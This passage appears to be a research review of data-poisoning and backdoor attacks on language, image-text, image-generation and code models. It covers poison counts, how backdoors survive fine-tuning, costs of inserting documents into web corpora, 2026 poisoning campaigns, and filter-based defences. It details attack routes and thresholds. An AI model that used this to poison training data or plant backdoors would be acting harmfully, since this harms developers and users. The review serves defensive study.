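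A trigger also doesn't explain why size should matter. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible explanation. It reports that fine-tuned models tend to drift back towards their pretraining behaviour when trained further, and that this tendency grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data. This could help a backdoor from pretraining survive in a larger model, but it should help a brand preference survive too.

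### Overlap with the post-training data

A second explanation is that survival depends on how directly the clean data works against the planted behaviour. Zhan and colleagues analyse a single clean training step. If L is the model's loss on the backdoor examples (low when the backdoor is strong), then

L after the step ≈ L before − η × (g_b · g_c)

where η is the learning rate, g_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss and g_c is the gradient of the loss on clean data. The product in brackets is negative when the two kinds of data pull the parameters in opposite directions, and the clean step then weakens the backdoor. When it is near zero, the step has little effect.

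This accounts well for the German backdoor and the failed attack on safety training, since in both cases the clean data taught the opposite of what the attacker wanted. Clean data that only shares a subject with the backdoor is apparently not enough to remove it. Half of the main fine-tuning data for the agents that ran the attacker's command concerned command-line work or code, and the backdoor survived.

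Overlap is a less clear explanation for the brand preferences, because Graf and colleagues fine-tuned on general chat and safety conversations, which presumably rarely compare Boeing with Airbus. Larger models might apply what they learn in those conversations to more subjects, including brands, but no one has measured this.

### Different sizes and different tests

The two trends may not conflict, because survival could fall with size among very small models and rise among larger ones. Nearly all the decline in survival of the brand preferences happened between 65 million and 709 million parameters, and the smallest agent had 600 million. From 709 million to 1.3 billion, the share that survived rose slightly at all three poison rates, though the increases were too small to mean much on such a short test.

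Both teams also changed the test format between pretraining and post-training. Graf and colleagues tested each pretrained model in the format of its poison and each fine-tuned model in a chat format. When the poison had no speaker labels, the smallest model kept about half of the planted preference and the largest kept none. With question-and-answer labels, which are closer to chat, the largest model kept 11%. Larger models may tie a preference more closely to the kind of document it came from. If so, they would seem to forget more when they had only stopped showing the preference in chat.

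For the agents, the change of format probably had the opposite effect and hid the backdoor until fine-tuning. This mismatch could partly explain both the apparent growth of one behaviour and the apparent loss of the other.

The scoring also differs. An agent needed only one success in 32 tries, whereas the brand test checked which of two sentences the model assigned a higher probability, so a slight preference and a strong one gave the same result. Before fine-tuning, the shift had levelled off at about 20 points in every model at the highest poison rate, so the preference may have been stronger in some models than in others without the test detecting it.

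### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive test would plant both behaviours in one family of models, from about 65 million parameters to at least 4 billion. Each behaviour would have two versions, one with a trigger and one without, and a harmless action could replace the attacker's command. If the four versions don't interfere with each other, a single pretraining run could include all of them, so five model sizes with three seeds each would take 15 runs.

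The researchers would adjust the poison counts so that each behaviour was equally strong at every model size before post-training. Otherwise, if larger models learned a behaviour better, it could look as if the behaviour survived better in them. They would then fine-tune each model twice, once on clean data that includes requests similar to the poisoned ones with normal answers, and once on data without such requests. Before and after fine-tuning, they would test every model in both the poison's format and the chat format, using the same metric throughout.

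If the trigger is responsible, the brand preference should survive better in larger models when it has a trigger and worse when it doesn't. If overlap is responsible, the trend should change with the fine-tuning data. If the trends come from differences in the tests or size ranges, the curves for the two behaviours should look alike when researchers use the same tests and model sizes for both.

Even the largest model in such a family would be much smaller than the largest commercial models. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers include harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs, at several poison rates, and check which ones remain after post-training.

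## Poison counts in image-text, image-generation and code models

Models that match pictures with captions, generate pictures or complete code also learn from public data, and by 2023 researchers had poisoned all three kinds with a few hundred examples or fewer. Most did not check whether the required number stays the same as the training set grows. In the studies that did, the number of clean examples about the same subject as the poison often mattered more than the training set's total size.

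### Image-text models

An image-text model such as OpenAI's CLIP has two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves the embeddings of a picture and its caption closer together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. The trained model can label a picture by comparing the picture's embedding with those of descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". A poisoned example is a picture whose caption describes something else.

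Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained CLIP models on three million image-caption pairs from the web. In their first attack, they tried to make a model give one particular image a wrong label of their choice. This worked 40% of the time with three poisoned pairs, or one in a million. Their second attack was a backdoor triggered by a small patch, and it worked 50% of the time with 300 poisoned pairs (0.01%).

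They also tried the first attack on a collection of 15 million pictures, where 15 poisoned pairs, the same rate as before, worked only 20% of the time. They judged this collection not much harder to poison than the first, but five times as many pairs succeeded half as often. Clean data may well dilute this attack, probably because the targeted picture resembles many clean pictures with correct captions. The comparison is rough, though, because the two collections differ in content and the researchers estimated success from only 32 models.

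Carlini and Terzis directly tested how the backdoor scales with training set size, four years before the pretraining experiments on language models. To save computation, they measured how much more similar the model's representations of two images became when both had the patch. With 300 poisoned pairs, this score hardly changed as the training set grew from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. With 75, it stayed high up to 1 million pairs but dropped at 2 million and 3 million.

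The researchers concluded that the training set can grow without weakening the attack, as long as there are enough poisoned pairs to begin with. A fixed poison rate fits their results as well as a constant count does. The backdoor stayed strong in every run with a poison rate of at least 0.0075% and weakened in the two with 0.00375% or less. If the attack always needed a rate of 0.005%, 300 poisoned pairs would have been enough for every training set, and 75 would have been enough only for training sets of up to 1.5 million pairs. Unlike Souly and colleagues, the researchers have no two results that together rule out a fixed rate.

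For the original CLIP, which trained on 400 million pairs, a constant count would mean a few hundred poisoned pairs, while a rate of 0.005% would mean 20,000.

Larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time. The smaller models were also less accurate in general, and even the largest is a twentieth the size of the smallest language model in the pretraining experiments.

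Later research on defences has used similar attacks. In *CleanCLIP* (2023), researchers planted 1,500 poisoned pairs in the same three-million-pair collection, and *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) makes the same assumptions about the attacker as Carlini and Terzis. Researchers need a working backdoor to test a defence, but they don't need to find the smallest number of poisoned examples that can create one.

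### Triggers that also occur in clean data

Clean pictures almost never contain the patch. In *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead used common words as triggers, so that ordinary users would set off the backdoor without the attacker's help. They fine-tuned CLIP on three datasets. One contains questions about medical images. In the other two, the model receives a picture and a description of a change, and has to find the picture that matches the result.

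In the strongest version of the attack, the researchers changed the correct answer in every training example that contained the chosen word.

| Collection | Training examples | Examples with the word, all poisoned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE (medical questions) | 4,919 | 10 | 99.6% |
| CIRR (everyday pictures) | 28,225 | 116 | 98.6% |
| FashionIQ (clothing) | 18,000 | 1,532 | 97.8% |

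For CIRR, success means that the attacker's picture came first in the results, and for FashionIQ that it was among the first ten.

The counts, which run from 10 to 1,532, reflect only how often each word occurs in its collection, so none of them is a threshold. The runs that left some examples with the word clean are more informative. If P examples with the word are poisoned and C are clean, the one-weight model predicts a success rate of P / (P + C).

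| Collection | Poisoned examples | Clean examples with the word | Predicted success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 5 | 5 | 50% | 46% |
| CIRR | 70 | 46 | 60% | 74% (first five results) |
| CIRR | 70 | 116 | 38% | 57% (first five results) |
| FashionIQ | 919 | 613 | 60% | 69% (first 50 results) |
| FashionIQ | 919 | 1,532 | 37% | 33% (first 50 results) |

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because measured success depends on how many results one counts. In the first CIRR row, for example, the attacker's picture ranked first only 44% of the time. Still, with the poison count fixed, success fell on both collections as the number of clean examples containing the word rose.

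A second trigger word on CIRR supports the same conclusion. It occurred in 212 examples, of which the researchers poisoned 127. That is 80% more poisoned examples than for the first word but the same 60% share, and the success rate was about the same. This is close to a direct test of the rare-trigger explanation, which predicts a constant count only if clean data hardly ever contains the trigger. A larger collection of the same kind would contain a common word more often, so an attacker would need more poisoned examples. Zhang, Yu and colleagues did not test this, since they never changed the size of a collection.

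The quality of the poisoned examples also mattered. The 70 added to CIRR in the third row were adapted from real examples. When a chatbot wrote the text for another 70 without seeing the images, the attacker's image reached the top five results only 2% of the time.

### Image generators and the images of one concept

A diffusion model generates pictures from text. During training, it learns to remove random noise added to pictures, using their captions as a guide. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. A poisoned example is a captioned picture that teaches the model to associate a word with the wrong appearance.

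Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) designed Nightshade to change what a model draws for an everyday word, so that a request for a dog might produce a cat. They offer it as a tool for artists and companies that don't want others to train on their pictures without permission. The attack has no rare trigger, so the poison has to outweigh the clean pictures of dogs in the training set.

The pictures linked to a single concept make up a very small part of the training data. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, about 0.1% are linked to the word "dog". More than 92% of the concepts Shan and colleagues counted are each linked to less than 0.04% of the collection, or 240,000 pictures. Poison equal to 1% of such a concept's pictures is fewer than 2,400 pictures, while 1% of the whole collection is six million. Across 15 concepts, the attack worked better on rarer ones.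 The number of pictures linked to a concept or to closely related words predicted success better than the frequency of the word alone.

One model was trained from scratch on a million image-text pairs, which included an average of 2,260 clean pictures related to each concept. Attacks using 500 simple mislabelled pictures succeeded 77% of the time, and those using 1,000 succeeded 92% of the time, as judged by an automatic classifier. When the pictures were optimised to have a stronger effect, about 100 were enough, and 50 worked 70–80% of the time.

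They then added more clean pictures related to the target concept. The number of optimised pictures needed for 90% success grew in proportion, and averaged 2% of the related clean pictures. If f is the share of the training set related to the concept and D is the total number of pictures, then

threshold count ≈ 0.02 × f × D.

When a developer enlarges the training set without changing its mix of subjects, f stays the same and the attacker needs proportionally more poison. When all the new pictures are about other things, f falls as D rises and the attacker needs the same amount of poison as before. The required count is therefore not always constant, although the poison is still a minute share of the whole training set.

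Two per cent is also far less than the simple formula P / (P + C) would require. For that share to succeed 90% of the time, each optimised picture would need the weight of about 450 clean ones. Shan and colleagues suggest that the effects of clean pictures of a concept partly cancel because the pictures vary so much, whereas the optimised ones all push the model in the same direction.

Most of their other experiments updated already trained models with 100,000 new image-text pairs (50,000 according to the paper's appendix). These models had already been trained on an average of 986,000 pictures related to each concept, over 400 times as many as the model trained from scratch. Yet 750 mislabelled pictures still gave 85% success, and about 100 optimised ones were again enough. If related pictures were as common in the update as in the earlier training data, the update would contain only 80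 to 160 clean ones for each concept. The amount of poison needed therefore seems to depend mainly on the clean data in the same update. Similarly, earlier clean training made little difference to how easily Pythia learned the German backdoor.

The often-quoted figure of 100 poisoned pictures applies to small training runs and to updates to existing models. If the 2% rule held for a model trained from scratch on 600 million pictures, poisoning an average concept with 986,000 related pictures would take about 20,000 poisoned pictures. That is 200 times as many, but only 0.003% of the data. Shan and colleagues did not train a model at that scale, which would have been very expensive.

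The attack still worked 84% of the time after the researchers updated a model with 500 poisoned pictures and then trained it on 200,000 more clean pairs.

Damaging a model's generated images in general took much more poison. The researchers had to attack 250 concepts at once, with 100 poisoned images each, before the images generated for unrelated prompts became clearly worse. Those 25,000 poisoned images made up at least a fifth of the data used to update the model. The model trained from scratch needed about 50,000 poisoned images, or 5% of its training data, for similar damage.

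The evidence on model size is weak. About 100 optimised pictures were enough to poison both Stable Diffusion 2, with 865 million parameters, and Stable Diffusion XL, with 2.6 billion. But these models also differ in design and original training data, so the similar counts don't show that size is unimportant.

### Code models

Code models are language models trained mostly on public source code. A poisoned example is a source file that contains an insecure choice where programmers would normally make a safe one. The attacker wants the model to suggest that choice to programmers. The trigger is usually an ordinary situation, such as the point where a program selects an encryption method, because the attacker can't control what a programmer types.

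In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) poisoned two autocompletion systems trained on 2,800 public code repositories. One used GPT-2, with over 100 million parameters, and the other, Pythia, used an older type of network and is unrelated to the language models of that name. The researchers added at least 800 poisoned files for each planted behaviour. The GPT-2 system then gave an outdated encryption setting as its first suggestion 100% of the time, up from 0%, and an outdated security protocol 91% of the time, up from 2%. In Pythia, the encryption attack failed and the protocol attack succeeded 40% of the time. The researchers did not vary the size of the training set or the model while holding the number of poisoned files fixed, so their results do not show how the number needed changes with either.

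*TrojanPuzzle* (2023) includes both tests. The researchers fine-tuned CodeGen models on 80,000 Python files, 160 of them poisoned, and then repeated the attack with the same 160 poisoned files in a set of 160,000. They tried to plant four kinds of security weakness with three versions of the attack, which differed in how much of the insecure code the poisoned files showed openly. The table gives the share of test prompts for which at least one of ten suggestions contained the planted code, averaged over the four weaknesses and three passes through the data.

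| Insecure code in the poisoned files | 350 million parameters, 80,000 files | 350 million parameters, 160,000 files | 2.7 billion parameters, 80,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly present | 41.9% | 36.3% | 35.4% |
| Disguised | 41.3% | 34.8% | 34.6% |
| Only partly present | 20.4% | 20.0% | 18.5% |

Doubling the clean data had little effect. For one weakness, the researchers went up to 240,000 files, and the best success rates were within three percentage points of those with 80,000. They attribute this to large language models' ability to memorize rare examples. The small declines in the first two rows could be due to dilution or chance. The researchers did not repeat these runs with other poison counts, so it's unclear how many extra poisoned files would offset the declines.

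The weakness chosen for the largest training set also arises in an unusually rare situation. In a comparable part of the data, only 88 of roughly 240,000 files contained the safe version of the code. The smallest training set would therefore have contained about 30 such files and the largest about 90, both fewer than the 160 poisoned files. A common programming situation would be a harder test of whether the poison count stays constant.

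Clean examples of the safe code don't explain all the differences between weaknesses. The hardest weakness to plant had the most clean examples, at 1,345 files, but one of the two easiest had 862. The researchers point to how familiar the insecure code already was. For the hardest weakness, it appeared only seven times in the 18,310 repositories collected, compared with 87 and 504 times for the two easiest. This resembles the finding that a false fact is easier to plant if the model already rates it as plausible.

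The larger CodeGen model was slightly less vulnerable than the smaller one, whereas in most families of chat models the larger versions learned more from the same poison. Two CodeGen sizes are too few to establish a trend. The larger model learned the third version of the attack faster, with 27% success after one pass against 18% for the smaller model, but its success rate declined in later passes and ended below the smaller model's.

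Newer studies use much larger code models but don't isolate the effect of model size or training data. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied earlier attacks to models with 7 to 34 billion parameters to test a detector. They varied the poison rate between 1% and 5%, along with the number of passes and the random seed, to obtain a diverse set of poisoned models.

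In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) trained models with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters to write vulnerable code when a programmer used a certain formatting style. For one type of flaw, the 32-billion-parameter model did so 95% of the time. Their attacker fine-tunes the model and then publishes it for others to download. Because the training sets of about 14,000 to 33,000 examples per flaw are the attacker's own, we can't use their size to estimate how many poisoned files someone would have to slip into another developer's data.

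Attacks that make a code model worse in general again seem to depend on the percentage of training data poisoned. In *Train in Vain* (2026), researchers altered code so that anyone who trained on it without permission would get a worse model. The damage was clear when they altered 10% of the training data, and it grew at 50% and 100%. One model, StarCoderBase, lost nearly all the benefit of fine-tuning when only 1% was altered.

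### Which experiments tested scale

The table lists the main experiments in which the attacker only adds or changes training data.

| Model and study | Planted behaviour | Poison count | Total training data | Model size (parameters) | Varied with the count fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text, Carlini and Terzis | Wrong label for one picture | 3 (40% success) | 3 million pairs | 29 million | Data, but in two different collections |
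| Image-text, Carlini and Terzis | Wrong label for any picture with a patch | 300 (50% success) | 3 million pairs | 1 to 30 million | Data and model size |
| Image-text, Zhang, Yu and colleagues | Chosen answer after a common word | 10, 116 and 1,532 | 4,919, 28,225 and 18,000 examples | Several CLIP designs | Neither |
| Image generation, Shan and colleagues | Wrong picture for a common word | about 100 | 1 million pairs, or an update of up to 100,000 | 865 million, 2.6 billion and two others | Neither, but the count needed rose with clean data on the concept |
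| Code, Schuster and colleagues | Insecure suggestions | 800 or more | 2,800 repositories | over 100 million (GPT-2) | Neither |
| Code, *TrojanPuzzle* | Insecure suggestions | 160 | 80,000 to 240,000 files | 350 million and 2.7 billion | Data and model size |

The counts are hard to compare, partly because the models were trained for different numbers of passes over their data. Carlini and Terzis used 30 passes, so the 300 poisoned pairs led to 9,000 exposures. The 10 poisoned medical questions led to 1,000 exposures over 100 passes. Language model pretraining typically uses most documents only once or a few times, so 10 poisoned examples in one of these experiments may result in more exposure to poison than 250 poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus.

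## What it costs to get a fixed number of documents into a corpus

Nearly all the experiments so far began with the poison already in the training data. An outside attacker can only publish documents and hope that some of them get there. A crawler has to fetch the page, software has to extract its text, filters have to keep it, and the developer has to include it in the training sample. If a published document has probability p of passing all these steps, an attacker who needs P documents in the corpus has to publish about P/p.

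For most web pages p is small. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes a corpus built from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive. The snapshots contained 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules about spam, adult content and text quality reduced them to 38.7 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, or 3.8% of the original. Many of the duplicates were probably the same page captured in several snapshots, so leaving a poisoned page online for years would not by itself put many copies in the corpus.

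### Sixty dollars for 0.01% of an image collection

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that about $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned pictures. Large image collections are often just lists of captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. Some of those addresses belong to lapsed domains, which anyone can buy.

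They also tested whether such pictures would affect a model even though the attacker could not change the captions. They trained an image-text model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the collection, in their own copy. The model then gave a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time. Buying the domains that hosted pictures with suitable captions would have cost up to $1,000. They reported no results for fewer pictures, so a smaller number might also work.

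Their second estimate concerns Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of it, and a malicious edit that is live when a snapshot is made stays in the snapshot even if volunteers undo the edit minutes later. They conservatively estimate that an attacker could have got malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. English Wikipedia has millions of articles, so 250 articles would be a tiny part of that 6.5%. But Carlini and colleagues do not expect anyone to reach these percentages, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals.

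Six of the image collections, including LAION-400M, now come with a digital fingerprint of each picture, and the most popular download program can reject pictures that don't match. But this check also rejects many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their fingerprints. Most of the mismatches came from harmless changes such as resizing. Three newer collections were released without fingerprints after the researchers had published their warning. The researchers also advised Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, to take snapshots in random order or to hold them back until moderators have caught bad edits, but they don't report that it has done so.

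Neither remedy helps with the open web, where there is no trusted original to compare a page with. Most pretraining text comes from the open web, and Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the corpus Graf and colleagues studied.

### Following a comment from the page to the corpus

Graf and colleagues estimated p for public comments on other people's web pages, which are one route into that much larger pool. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies together the probabilities of getting through each stage. The last column of the table applies those probabilities to 190,000 pages.

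| Stage | Chance of passing | Pages left out of 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | about 6,500 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | about 4,600 |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% | about 255 |

The product is about 0.13%, so getting 250 poisoned pages into the corpus takes roughly 190,000 attempts. Most of these fail immediately because the page has no comments, and only about 6,500 result in a comment.

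The first figure comes from a scan of 181,857 pages in a Common Crawl snapshot from late 2025. The last combines three filters from the Olmo 3 pipeline. General rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, a test for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder. These filters apply to whole pages, and a comment of about 37 words is a small part of most pages. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%. Repeatedly rewording the comments with a language model, using feedback from the filters, did not significantly improve survival.

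To avoid the risk of harming live websites and their users, Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in archived pages with poisoned ones before running the extraction and filtering software. They tested posting only on websites they had set up on their own computers.

This makes the estimate optimistic for the attacker, since an archived page doesn't show whether a site has spam filters or moderators. In a separate count of about 373,000 pages with comment systems, only 23% accepted comments without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages and the other probabilities stayed the same, 250 documents would take about 820,000 attempts.

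The target of 250 is also based on much longer documents. The gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of this length has around 50. If the attack's success depends on the total amount of poisoned text, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the corpus and over six million attempts. No one has measured how many short comments it takes to plant a backdoor. Graf and colleagues showed that comments like these can shift a model's brand preferences, but they put far more than 250 into the training data.

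Some developers add another stage, in which a language model rewrites web text in cleaner prose. In a test on a few hundred documents per attack, the gibberish attack survived rewriting in only 1.2% of documents, a trigger for harmful answers in 6.7%, and claims that one brand is better than another in 65.3%. If rewritten text replaced the original, an attacker would need more than 80 times as many documents to create a gibberish backdoor, but only about 1.5 times as many to plant an opinion.

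### Why advertisements did not work

Graf and colleagues found that poisoning a corpus through advertisements fails at the extraction stage, although advertising looks like a simpler way to put text on other people's pages. Automated exchanges sell space on a vast number of sites, and the site owners don't approve each advertisement. However, Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before a browser runs the scripts that fetch the advertisements. Among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none held a text advertisement.

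The result is nearly the same for crawlers that run the scripts. On 10,000 pages loaded this way, three quarters of the ad slots displayed their advertisement in a separate frame, whose contents do not become part of the page's text. Another 5.6% of the slots contained text, but in the examples the researchers inspected, all of it was automatic link suggestions or stray code. A route that reaches many human readers can therefore have a p of practically zero.

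### Does a larger corpus help the attacker?

Souly and colleagues' argument that larger training sets help the attacker rests on there being more places to plant documents. Carlini and colleagues add that the demand for more data has led developers to scrape a wider range of untrusted sources. But the number of poisoned documents in the finished training set is, on average,

attacker's pages in the crawl × share of the crawl used for training.

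A larger crawl can increase the first factor, while stricter filtering or a smaller sample reduces the second. Suppose a crawl the size of Olmo 3's contains 10,000 of an attacker's pages, and the pipeline treats them like any other page.

| Change | Attacker's pages in the crawl | Share used for training | Expected poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 3.8% | 384 |
| Crawl doubles and finds twice as many attacker's pages | 20,000 | 3.8% | 768 |
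| The same, but stricter filters keep the corpus at 9.7 billion documents | 20,000 | 1.9% | 384 |
| Crawl doubles but finds no more of the attacker's pages, with the stricter filters | 10,000 | 1.9% | 192 |
| Original crawl, but the developer trains on a random quarter of the filtered corpus | 10,000 | about 1% | 96 |

The argument that growth helps the attacker holds in the second row, where the corpus grows because the developer keeps more of the web, and the number of the attacker's pages in it grows at the same rate. But in the fourth row, the crawl has doubled and the attacker is worse off. Having more places to publish also helps only slightly if the attacker is posting comments, because they would try 190,000 pages and a single corpus draws on billions.

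These figures are averages, so an attacker who plans for an average of 250 documents to get through will end up with fewer about half the time. If each page got through or failed independently, planning for an average of about 280 would give a 95% chance of at least 250. But pages from one website tend to pass or fail together, so an attacker who relied on a few sites would need a wider margin.

If we assume that filters treat poisoned pages like any others, our estimate of how many get through can be far too high or far too low. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected the output of a public service that generates faulty text and code for AI crawlers, and ran it through published filtering pipelines. The pipeline for C4, an older web corpus, kept 50.8% of the faulty text. The pipeline for FineWeb, a newer corpus, kept 13.0%, and a third, which relies on a trained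 quality classifier, kept 0.1%. If a crawl contained 10,000 such pages, about 5,000 would get through the C4 pipeline and about 10 would get through the third. Part of the removal was accidental, because a rule against text with too few ordinary words discarded much of the faulty text and even more real technical documentation.

Code got through much more easily. A public pipeline for source code kept 93.6% of the faulty samples and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. The researchers had checked some of the faulty samples by hand and found errors in two thirds of them. The pipeline tests whether code has the right form, which most of these samples had. But it takes its files from code repositories, so faulty code on a web page would not reach it unless someone also uploaded the code to a repository.

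### Public attempts to poison training data

The service is part of a campaign that went public in January 2026. Landymore (2026) reported in Futurism that the organisers wanted to damage AI systems and were asking website owners to pass the faulty material on to crawlers. Nobody knew then how many website owners would take part. By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing a growing movement.

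Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured how much of this material had reached Common Crawl. Between January and June 2026, the archive stored 564 distinct documents from three websites that people had disclosed on Reddit. Only 14 came from the poisoning service. The other 550 came from two "tarpits", sites that generate endless pages of nonsense to waste a crawler's time. Another 4,353 documents came from two sites run by the developer of a different tarpit. All of these sites belonged to the tools' makers. The researchers also checked one independent copy of the poisoning service and found none of its pages in the archive.

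They then looked for the same material in FineWeb, which includes crawls up to June 2025. In two crawls that had captured 36 pages from one tarpit, they found only one page among more than 443 million FineWeb documents. That agrees with their estimate that FineWeb's filters keep 3% of such pages. At that rate, getting 250 documents into the corpus would require more than 8,000 captured pages.

Even thousands of documents from the campaign or the tarpits would not be comparable to the 250 in the pretraining experiments, which were all used to train one response to one trigger. The campaign's documents contain unrelated mistakes, and the tarpits produce random prose. This material is closer to poison that lowers a model's general quality. The effect of such poison depends on its share of the training data, and a few thousand documents among billions are a negligible share. Zhang, Jiang and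 colleagues did not train a model on the material, so its effect is unknown.

### Effects that came through search

The most visible successful attacks of 2026 worked through web search, not training data. Many AI assistants search the web when a user asks a question and base their answer on the pages they find. Because the model reads these pages directly, a false page can affect the answer within hours, and the attacker doesn't need a minimum number of documents.

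*DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the search engine's AI summary included the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Members of a Reddit community devoted to misleading AI had been spreading a similar story about his vice president. The community had gained 46,000 followers since January, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The incident shows that a planted falsehood can get into a search summary, but not that any model learned it in training.

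State-backed campaigns work on a larger scale, and two sources give evidence of attempts to influence language models. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) recalls that in early 2025 NewsGuard, which monitors misinformation, warned that a Russian network called Pravda was flooding the web with Kremlin narratives for language models to repeat. According to Wullman's *124 reports in nine days* (2026), an institute backed by Israel published 124 reports on Gaza, genocide and antisemitism, using technology designed to get them cited by ChatGPT and similar tools.

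For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four assistants around the Latvian election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants find their sources, which again points to search.

GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. GDI deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, where a search returns few other pages, so the figure is weak evidence of how the models answer ordinary questions. To find out whether any of these claims had also entered the models through training, researchers would have to ask the same questions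 with web search off and compare the answers with those of models trained before the campaigns began.

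## What it costs to find a fixed number of documents in a growing corpus

If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, those documents become harder to find as the corpus grows. A corpus of 30 trillion tokens holds about 30 billion documents at 1,000 tokens each, so 250 poisoned documents would be one in 120 million. A filter that caught all 250 but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean documents would produce 30 million false alarms, or 120,000 for every poisoned document. Checking the flagged documents by hand, at one minute each, would take one person about 250 years of full-time work.

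Deleting everything the filter flags takes far less work than checking it, and the developer loses only 0.1% of the corpus. That share stays the same as the corpus grows, whereas the work of checking grows in proportion. Deletion can still harm the model if the false alarms fall mostly on one kind of text, such as technical documentation. The developer also doesn't learn whether anyone attacked the model or what the trigger was.

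Running a filter of a fixed size takes a smaller fraction of training compute as models grow. A classifier with M parameters needs about 2 × M operations to process a token, while training a model with N parameters takes about 6 × N operations per token. If the classifier processes only the text used for training, filtering takes M/(3N) as much compute as training. For a classifier with 1 billion parameters, that is 2.6% of the compute used to train a 13-billion-parameter model and 0.26% for a model ten times as large.

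### How many documents a filter has to catch

A filter doesn't have to find every poisoned document, because an attack fails if too few remain. If an attacker has placed β documents in the corpus and the attack needs β*, the filter has to catch a share greater than

1 − β*/β.

The table applies this to the gibberish backdoor, whose threshold is somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. A cautious developer would aim to leave no more than 100 in the corpus.

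| Poisoned documents in the corpus | Share to catch if the attack needs 250 | Share to catch to leave 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | any | 60% |
| 500 | more than 50% | 80% |
| 2,500 | more than 90% | 96% |
| 25,000 | more than 99% | 99.6% |

An attacker can compensate for a filter by placing more documents. If the filter catches 90% of the poison, the attacker must place ten times as many, and if it catches 99%, 100 times as many. Two filters that each catch 90% would together catch 99% if their mistakes were independent, but filters often miss the same documents.

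*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* argues that filters must catch almost every poisoned document, but that is true only if the attacker can place many times the threshold count. In single runs on the largest agent, the rare-trigger backdoor worked at least once in 32 tries on 20.0% of prompts with about 500,000 poisoned documents, 0.8% with 50,000, and 1.4% with 2,500. Catching 90% of the 500,000 documents might therefore have greatly weakened this attack, though not stopped it completely.

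An average catch rate can be misleading because documents from one attacker tend to resemble each other. A filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents on average might catch everything from nine attackers and nothing from the tenth. The resemblance can also help the developer, since one confirmed poisoned document may reveal a trigger or phrase that can be used to find the others.

### Filters that judge the text

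Deduplication removes documents that are copies or near-copies of others. It thwarts an attacker who publishes one page 250 times, but writing 250 different pages isn't much harder. When Graf and colleagues added deduplication to their pipeline, just as many pages with poisoned comments survived, probably because the rest of each page was different.

A perplexity filter should easily catch the gibberish documents, which each contain 400 to 900 random tokens, but it is little use against poison in ordinary prose. The documents that planted the agent backdoor most effectively stated a rule in plain text. They contain much less that a filter could detect than the conversation transcripts, which worked less well.

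Quality filters have a similar weakness because they mostly measure style. One of Graf and colleagues' test comments claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page containing it easily passed the quality filter. A developer could also filter out text formatted as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, which was the format of Graf and colleagues' main brand-preference poison. But when the researchers removed the speaker labels, the preference in their largest pretrained model still shifted by 18.2 points, compared with 19.0 with the labels.

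Rewriting the text with a language model before training also filters out poison, though unevenly. Graf and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o mini rephrase poisoned pages one paragraph at a time in the style of Wikipedia. The table shows their results converted to catch rates.

| Planted content | Documents | Still present after rewriting | Equivalent catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | 1.2% | 98.8% |
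| Repeated prompt after a trigger | 310 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Trigger for harmful answers | 300 | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| Claim that one brand is better | 300 | 65.3% | 34.7% |

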